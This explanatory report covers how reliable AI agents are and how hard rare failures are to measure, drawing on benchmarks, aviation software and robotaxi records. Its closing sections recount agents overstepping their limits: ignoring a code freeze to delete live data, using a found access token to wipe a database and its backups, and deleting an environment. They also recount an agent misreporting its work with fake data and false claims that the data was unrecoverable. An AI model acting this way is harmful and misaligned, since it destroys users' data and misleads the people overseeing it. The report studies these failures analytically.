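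An organisation can tolerate more inconsistency from an agent if someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their unreliability, because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. They think an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. They propose that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real use, much as regulators certify aircraft.

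### Repeated success in newer models

Later tests of more capable models have found the same gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. Researchers describe it with two measures. The first, written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, written pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If a model succeeded on c of n runs, and C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, then:

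pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a model gets a question right in five runs out of six. Any four of those runs include at least one success, so pass@4 is 100%. Only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four exclude the failed run, so pass^4 is 33%. Developers who want to show a model's best performance may report the first figure, but an airline that gets one attempt per customer should care more about the second.

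Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied both measures to 18 recent models. They used questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The five best models got between 96% and 98% of questions right on a single attempt. When a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in all, the average for those five fell to 85.8%.

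That is better than if every answer carried the same risk of error. A model with a 97% chance of success on each of 16 independent attempts would get them all right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because the errors tended to fall on the same questions. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which suggests that a company could avoid many of these errors by not giving the models tasks that involve images.

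To expose failures, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model on an earlier panel had got wrong, so their results exaggerate how often models get easy questions wrong in general. Individual human raters, working without calculators or other aids, got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is lower than the best models' accuracy on a single attempt. The raters answered each question only once, so nobody knows how they would have done on 16 attempts.

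The gap is much wider on difficult work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 programming tasks in real software projects, running each model five times on every task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five runs for only nine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned full marks at least once on 36 tasks and on all five runs for 15. Claude Opus 5.5 would therefore suit a user who can make several attempts and check them, and GPT-6 Astra one who needs the first attempt to be right. Their average scores, which include partial credit, were too close to show which model was better.

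The same experiment shows that a model can get a similar total each time it repeats a benchmark and still be inconsistent on individual tasks. Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied more from run to run than those of any other model, and it earned full marks on all five runs for only one of the 100 tasks. Yet its average over all the tasks was the most stable of the seven models, because good runs on some tasks offset bad runs on others.

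Vrdoljak and colleagues selected the tasks to be hard for current models, so these figures aren't typical failure rates. Still, models have also fallen short in tests on everyday work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its own employees on tasks from its daily work.

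### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be studied separately from capability, because more capable agents are not automatically more reliable. In their results, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones.

The objection is correct for an agent that never fails, because it is perfectly consistent and no rewording can make it fail. But the difference matters until an agent is very close to perfect. To have even a 50% chance of completing 100 independent tasks without a mistake, an agent needs a 99.3% success rate per task. At 97%, which would be an excellent score on most benchmarks, its chance is about 5%.

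The newer studies give each side some support. On the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, the share of families a model answered correctly at least once exceeded the share it answered correctly every time by 80.1 percentage points for the least reliable model and 7.6 for the most reliable. The models with the highest accuracy on one attempt had fairly small gaps, as the objection predicts. But on the programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved more tasks at least once than GPT-6 Astra did, and fewer tasks every time. Greater capability seems to make a model reliable on tasks it has nearly mastered, but not on tasks near the limit of its ability. Developers keep giving agents harder work, so much of what agents do may stay near that limit.

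### Why a 50% time horizon says little about 99%

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents uses a 50% success rate, far below what most employers would accept. METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it, then finds the task length at which an AI agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the agent's 50% time horizon. It refers to the time people take, and the agent itself is usually much faster. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

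An agent with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon it put at about two hours and 17 minutes at the time, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user could rely on GPT-5 for the first third if they knew which tasks those were, but they can't learn that from the horizon.

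To calculate a horizon, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give its formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, α reflects its capability, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for a given success rate is the task length at which p equals that rate.

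For GPT-5, the horizon was two hours and 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Those two points imply a value for β of about 0.57. If the same curve held all the way up, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds. An imaginary agent with the same 50% horizon but a β of 2 would have very different prospects:

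| Success rate | GPT-5 | Imaginary agent with a steeper curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds (extrapolated) | 28 minutes |

The two agents would have the same 50% horizon, but when failure had to be rare, one could take on tasks more than 50 times as long as the other could.

The figure of 30 seconds is only a rough guide. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If mistakes in the test made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, so it would have no 99% horizon.

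How the success rate changes with task length is also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking between two and 30 minutes hardly get more difficult for AI as they get longer. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls within this range. If the success rate barely changes with length, a small error in measuring it greatly changes the estimated horizon.

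Even the 50% figures are imprecise. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised GPT-5's horizon to three hours and 34 minutes after adding and correcting tasks, with a plausible range from just under two hours to eight. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and used estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

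Horizons have grown a great deal since GPT-5. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the trends at 50% and 80% have been similar. If so, agents will become very reliable at tasks of a given length, but later than they reach 50% success. On the rough curve for GPT-5, the 99% horizon would have to double about eight times to reach the 50% horizon. METR found that 50% horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, so eight doublings would take about two years.

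Time horizons measured on benchmark tasks may not carry over to everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared them with data that OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons predicted from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Naam derived the predictions by converting scores on a general index of AI capability into time horizons, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and a definite test of success. It may also include requests that no one could have completed.

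## How much testing shows that a serious mistake is rare enough?

A 99% success rate is far too low for work in which one failure can kill people. The rarer a failure has to be, the more testing it takes to show that it is that rare, and the most dangerous work would require more testing than anyone could do. Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants ran into this limit decades ago.

### The rule of three

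Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its tasks, and each task is an independent trial, like another roll of the same die. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A tester who has seen n trials without a failure wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value that would give such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

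p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, but can't claim anything lower. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If there was one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

If a developer tries 10,000 prompts on a chatbot and gets no harmful answers, the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. If people use the chatbot a billion times a day, that rate still allows up to 300,000 harmful answers every day. The true number may be much smaller, or zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the limit to one harmful answer a day, the developer would need to test three billion prompts and get no harmful answers.

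Even this assumes that the prompts are a random sample of what users will ask, that the chatbot stays the same after the test, and that someone notices every harmful answer.

### One failure in a billion hours

The most commonly quoted target for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this takes about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years for a single unit. Ten thousand units running day and night would still need 34 years.

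The target is reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that if a system only just meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one catastrophic failure of that system over 30 years. Each aircraft has many such systems, so the combined risk is higher.

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion in the same year. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testers running one copy would wait more than a million years to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

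Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean test should lead someone to expect if they had no idea beforehand how reliable the program was. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a one-in-eleven chance of lasting another 10,000. Anyone much more confident than that must have reasons beyond the failure-free run.

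Repairing each fault as it appears gives diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired program. This is a particular problem for neural networks, because developers often correct them with further training, which can change their behaviour on unrelated tasks.

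Testing takes much less time for systems that get few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system had one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall from over a million years to 16 days. This doesn't help with flight controls, which process about ten inputs a second, but it is more relevant to AI models because a developer can run thousands of copies at once on simulated cases.

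By 2011, cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. Littlewood and Strigini warned that year, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test set-up and the method of judging the answers are trustworthy. In a test of a billion simulated conversations, every conversation has to be judged, and if another AI model does the judging, the failures it can't recognise will count as successes.

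### What engineers do instead

An airliner can carry three computers and use the output that at least two of them agree on, so that one faulty computer does no harm. This works well against worn-out parts, because parts in separate computers rarely break at the same moment. But software fails because of mistakes in its design, and three copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Engineers therefore tried having separate teams write their own versions.

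Butler and Finelli show how much depends on whether those versions fail independently. Suppose each of three versions gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two versions fail on the same run is about:

3 × (1/1,000,000)² = 3 in a trillion

That comes to roughly one failure in 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, the chance of a failure within an hour could be as high as about 1%.

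Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs to test whether their failures were independent. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams have no contact, because some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the others are more likely to fail too. Using different versions did improve reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure rates together would suggest.

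Engineers also rely on analysis of the design. They keep critical systems simple, change trusted designs in small steps, and prove mathematically that a program has certain properties. *Design for validation* recommends planning for this analysis from the start, so that a system's reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. But a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

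Little of this applies to a large neural network. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers learned from examples, and nobody can write down the right answer to every medical question, which a proof of correctness would require. But engineers can analyse the ordinary software around the network. For example, they can prove that an airline's payment system will never refund more than the passenger paid, whatever the AI agent requests.

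Even a perfect record with earlier models is weak evidence that a developer's next model will be safe enough. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give about 92%, which is far below the confidence a life-critical system needs. This calculation also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, but developers usually want a new AI model to do things earlier models could not.

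Limits on operating conditions carry over better, because a company can restrict an AI system to certain streets, customers or tools without anyone understanding the network. Monitoring doesn't require that understanding either, so it also carries over. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends checking every action with a shield that the agent can't disable, and matching the response to the danger, from extra logging to human confirmation or isolation of the whole system. Monitoring is good at finding frequent, mild failures, but it is less useful against a failure so rare and severe that the first case is a disaster.

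If all these measures together still fall short of the target, Littlewood and Strigini see two honest choices, either not using the system or openly accepting a higher risk, at least in its early years.

### The miles a self-driving car needs

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars, which rely heavily on neural networks, would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

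Less severe crashes are more common, so it takes fewer miles to learn about them. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a public data page from the largest American robotaxi company, gives human crash rates for the cities where Waymo operates. Applying the rule of three to those rates gives the following distances:

| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed to show a lower rate |
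|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death (the US average that RAND used) | 0.0109 | 275 million |

These are minimum distances for a fleet that has no such crashes. Real fleets have to drive farther, since even a perfect driver will sometimes be hit by someone else.

It takes much less testing to show that a system is unsafe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track. The system showed only six of the 14 skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers.

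### How Waymo accumulated its evidence

Waymo deployed its driverless service in stages, as Shah and colleagues recommend. It opened the service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin over the next four years. By October 2023, its cars had driven 7.14 million miles without a human driver. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo calculated that the cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% fewer than the 2.80 for human drivers.

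Stronger conclusions about more serious crashes required more miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed follow-up, covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It found significantly fewer crashes that caused injuries, set off airbags or caused suspected serious injuries than among human drivers. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less common (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and crashes that set off airbags were 91% less common (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

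The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by insurers, checked Waymo's record independently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that companies must send to the federal government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, so that they could compare them with police records of human crashes. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. If the human rate is exact, a standard calculation for 64 events gives a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 76% for this reduction.

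According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but Waymo had driven too few miles there for a reliable comparison. IIHS could make these comparisons only because Waymo publishes its mileage. Other companies don't, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates.

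By June 2026, Waymo's total had reached 271.3 million miles. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is probably at least 85%. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars seriously injure fewer people than human drivers would on the same streets.

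The total is also close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it doesn't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. RAND's figure is for a fleet with no deaths, while Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. Waymo has also changed its software many times, so the early miles are weaker evidence about the current version.

### Failures that testing missed

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. Cruise later estimated that a similar accident would have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, Cruise would have had to drive 30 million miles without such an accident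 to rule out even the higher rate, and it had driven far fewer without a human at the wheel.

Other failures were common, but only in rare situations. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had passed school buses that had stopped for children. Austin's school district had kept recording violations after Waymo updated the software. A car can drive a long way without meeting a stopped school bus, so its failure rate per mile can be low even if it often fails when it meets one.

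In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could fail to recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures. Some cars had driven past signs saying a ramp was closed (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November Waymo issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, which could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

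Days earlier, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department said that three cars had separately driven into construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo said that the closed-lane problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries.

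The crash statistics could not have revealed the freeway problem. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, and a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't add to the crash count. California responded by limiting the conditions in which the cars could operate, so they could keep driving on streets where their record was good.

Staged deployment has therefore worked fairly well for Waymo, in that the company found many faults while its cars injured fewer people than human drivers would have. This was possible because a single car crash can hurt only a few people.

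### Forecasting failures from a small sample

A pass-or-fail test doesn't measure how likely a model was to fail. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison might have had a one in a thousand chance of explaining it, or one in a billion, and the refusal would look the same. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to predict failures that had not yet appeared in testing.

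For each query, the researchers estimated the probability p that the model would produce a certain harmful output. They did this either from the probabilities that the model assigned to each word or by asking the same question many times. They then took the ten queries with the highest probabilities, because the worst queries often account for most of the danger, and converted each probability into a score:

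ψ = −log(−log p)

For the worst queries, this score fell roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare such a query was. Extending the line forecasts the score of the worst query in a much larger sample.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one in 10⁶ chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If this straight-line trend continues, the exponent falls by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. It would be about 2.67 for the worst query in 10,000, which is a chance of about one in 460, and about 1.78 for the worst in 100,000, which is a chance of about one in 60.

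Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close. The method underestimated this probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

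The method also gave fairly accurate forecasts of how often a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down, although only in multiple-choice questions. Neither set of experiments tested mistakes. The method should in principle work for mistakes too, but it requires an automatic way to recognise the failure, and a program can search an answer for the word "bleach" more easily than it can detect that a treatment plan overlooks a patient's allergy.

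The forecasts assume that users will ask the same kinds of question as the testers did. They also depend on ten data points, and the researchers checked them only up to 1,000 times the size of the original sample. Going from 10,000 test prompts to a billion daily uses is a 100,000-fold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold that far, but Butler and Finelli argued that a failure model that is accurate at moderate rates may be wrong at extremely low ones, where no feasible experiment could check it. An alarming forecast is therefore a good reason to delay a release, but a reassuring one is weaker evidence that the release is safe.

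### Many copies of one model

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and copies of one AI model are not independent. Four thousand human drivers would not all misread a closed ramp in the same way, but every car in Waymo's June recall had the same fault, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same triage assistant, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious error on any given day. If the errors are independent, about one hospital a day has a problem, and its neighbours can help. But if the same event causes the error everywhere, such as a faulty update or a new disease with unfamiliar symptoms, all 1,000 hospitals fail at once, about once every 1,000 days. The average number of errors is the same in both cases.

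Shared failures can also make a test look far more convincing than it is. If all the hospitals fail together, a 300-day trial has a 74% chance of finding no errors. Someone who counted each day at each hospital as independent would then have 300,000 error-free days and would conclude that the daily error rate was below one in 100,000, when the true rate is 100 times higher. Because the trial contains only 300 independent days, it can only show that the rate is below one in 100.

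A shield made from a similar model may also add little protection, because it may fail in the same cases as the model it checks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites recent experiments in which agents running the same model tended to fail together, and advises developers to measure how often that happens. A different model may make a better checker, but Knight and Leveson's result is a reason to measure how often those two models fail together as well.

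One advantage of shared software is that a company that finds a fault in one copy can correct every copy, whereas when one human driver learns from a mistake, other drivers go on making it. This prevents more harm if the first failure happens in one place, leaving time to act, than if it happens everywhere on the same day.

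## Why do systems that pass their tests still fail in use?

The rule of three assumes that test cases are a random sample of the cases a system will handle in use, but they rarely are. Testers tend to use complete, tidy cases and a copy of the live data. Running ten times as many such tests gives a more precise estimate of how the system performs on tidy cases, but no information about how it performs on incomplete or untidy ones.

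### Equal scores, different behaviour

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. It often causes failures because a clue that worked in the training data stops working. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes skin-lesion diagnosis software that relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they judged cancerous, so ink was a good sign of cancer in the training photographs. That clue would be missing if a clinic used the software before a doctor had examined the patient.

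Any model trained on those photographs would tend to develop the same fault. D'Amour and colleagues showed that models can also fail in ways that differ from one training run to the next, and they traced this to underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. Test scores can't distinguish these models, so the developer gets one of them by chance, and the models may behave very differently once conditions change.

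To demonstrate this, the researchers trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines the model's starting point. Each copy recognised about 76% of ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points across copies. On heavily pixelated photographs, their average accuracy was about 20%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones.

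They found the same thing in a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten copies varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. For two of the copies, predicted risks matched actual disease rates about equally well on each of the four familiar camera types, but the two differed markedly on the new one. A clinic with the new camera could not have told from the standard test which of these two copies it had. Only 287 images came from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the researchers calculated that the small sample was unlikely to explain the difference.

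For language, the researchers made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, and had them judge how similar two sentences were. All the versions did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and people's. The researchers then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some versions but only 0.3 in others. An employer choosing a version by its test score could have ended up with either kind.

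BERT is tiny by today's standards, and few organisations could afford to repeat the experiment by training a frontier model fifty times. Size alone may not solve the problem, since a larger image classifier trained on far more data also varied much more on damaged photographs than on ordinary ones. In a less direct comparison, the programming test by Vrdoljak and colleagues found that two current language models with similar average scores differed greatly in consistency. But those models come from different companies, so the difference may have causes other than luck in training.

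A developer who updates a model and gets the same test score can't assume that it will behave as before. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed around what the application requires. Testers can compare results for different groups of patients, switch to another camera, or change one detail in an otherwise identical case. The results suggest that developers can require a model to do well on such tests without losing accuracy on the standard one. These are ordinary robustness tests, but they only help if someone anticipates the relevant change, such as a new camera.

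### When members of the public ask the questions

Medical exam questions contain the facts a doctor would need, but patients may not know which facts those are. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which University of Oxford researchers studied the consequences with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

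The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. They also ran the models on the scenarios without participants. The table's figures come from the publisher's press release (Nature Asia, *Medicine*, 2026) and a news report on the trial (heise online, *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*).

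| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| People using their usual resources | 47% | about 43% |

People with a chatbot were therefore worse at identifying the condition than people without one, and no better at deciding what to do. The models themselves were also much worse at choosing what to do than at diagnosing, which a test of medical knowledge alone would have missed.

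Information got lost in both directions between participants and models. According to heise online, the models mentioned at least one correct condition in 65% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 94.9% when tested alone. Participants had often left out symptoms or described them wrongly. Even when a reply included a correct condition, many participants didn't include it in their answer. Bean and colleagues report that replies often mixed good and bad advice, and that participants struggled to tell them apart.

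The models also gave very different answers to slightly different questions. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Existing tests didn't predict any of this. The researchers compared the models' scores on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, with the results of people using the models. The models' exam scores were higher in 26 of 30 comparisons, and in some cases a model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* notes that tests with simulated patients, in which a computer program plays the user, didn't predict the poor results either. This is probably because a simulated patient describes its symptoms more fully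 than a worried person does, and reads the whole reply.

Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise online that the figures for models "alone" are somewhat misleading, because people with expertise probably wrote the queries. Her criticism of the 94.9% figure is fair, but it applies equally to most medical benchmarks and doesn't affect the comparison with the control group.

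The models in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for the information they need, but the evidence so far is mixed at best. In the triage study by Srirag and colleagues, even Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse when it had to gather the facts through conversation. One remedy is a chatbot that takes a structured medical history, so patients don't have to guess what matters. Bean and colleagues want developers to test such systems with diverse, real users before deployment, much as drug companies run clinical trials.

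### Facts that nobody wrote down

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to assign patients to beds. It tests the agent on last year's records, asks experienced nurses to review the agent's choices using the same records, and gets excellent results. On the agent's first day, a nurse tells her colleagues that the heart monitor by bed 12 is unreliable, but nobody types this into the system, so the agent puts a heart patient in bed 12.

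The test could not have caught this, because the reviewers were missing the same kind of information as the agent was. Repeating the test with more records wouldn't help. The hospital could instead have the agent recommend beds for a few weeks while the staff continue to assign them, then look into every disagreement. Some would be the agent's errors and some the nurses', but others would reveal facts that the staff know but the records don't include. The hospital could then record those facts or have the agent ask about them.

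Missing information also made the Replit incident worse. After the company's assistant deleted a production database in July 2025, it told the user, Jason Lemkin, that he could not get the data back, but he could by rolling the database back to an earlier state. According to SaaStr, the business community Lemkin founded, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin was unsure whether the agent had made up its answer or didn't know about the recovery options. Either way, a user who believed it might have given up on data that still existed.

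### What the agent did and what the system allowed

The missing documentation doesn't explain why the agent deleted the data. Lemkin had spent nine days building an app by describing what he wanted in ordinary language, known as vibe coding. By SaaStr's account, he had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction in capital letters eleven times. The agent then got empty results from a database query and ran commands that wiped the live data, which included records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

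The agent had already been unreliable. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes posts in which Lemkin complained that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports. The posts are a first-hand account from one side, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database. He wrote in a statement reproduced by NDTV that this "should never be possible".

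It was possible because Replit used the same database for trying out changes and for live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. The freeze was only written in a conversation, and nothing in the software enforced it. Replit also had no mode in which he could discuss plans with the agent without letting it change anything.

Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, making backups easier to restore, giving the agent access to the documentation and adding a planning mode. The planning mode offers less protection than the separate databases because, as SaaStr points out, it doesn't enforce a freeze once the agent resumes work.

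A similar accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds.

The agent had been working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, which hosted the database, explains that the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send a delete command. Railway's system accepted the token and carried out the command, as it would have for a human programmer.

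According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane put more of the blame on the surrounding systems than on the model. The token carried broad permissions, Railway's interface for programs required no confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but it gave programs no such grace period. Railway recovered the data, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48 hours would also apply to deletions by programs.

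Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about an outage in December 2025. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, relays the Financial Times' report that engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that a service was down for 13 hours. Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with the wrong access settings, and says the same could have happened with any developer tool. It adds that the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions.

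Both accounts could be true. To destroy something, an agent has to have permission and use it, and Amazon's explanation concerns the permission. But a human engineer with the same excessive permission might have been much less likely to delete the whole environment, so the agent's behaviour can still have contributed. Fortune (2026) also reports that internal Amazon documents listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed this reference before a meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI wasn't the cause.

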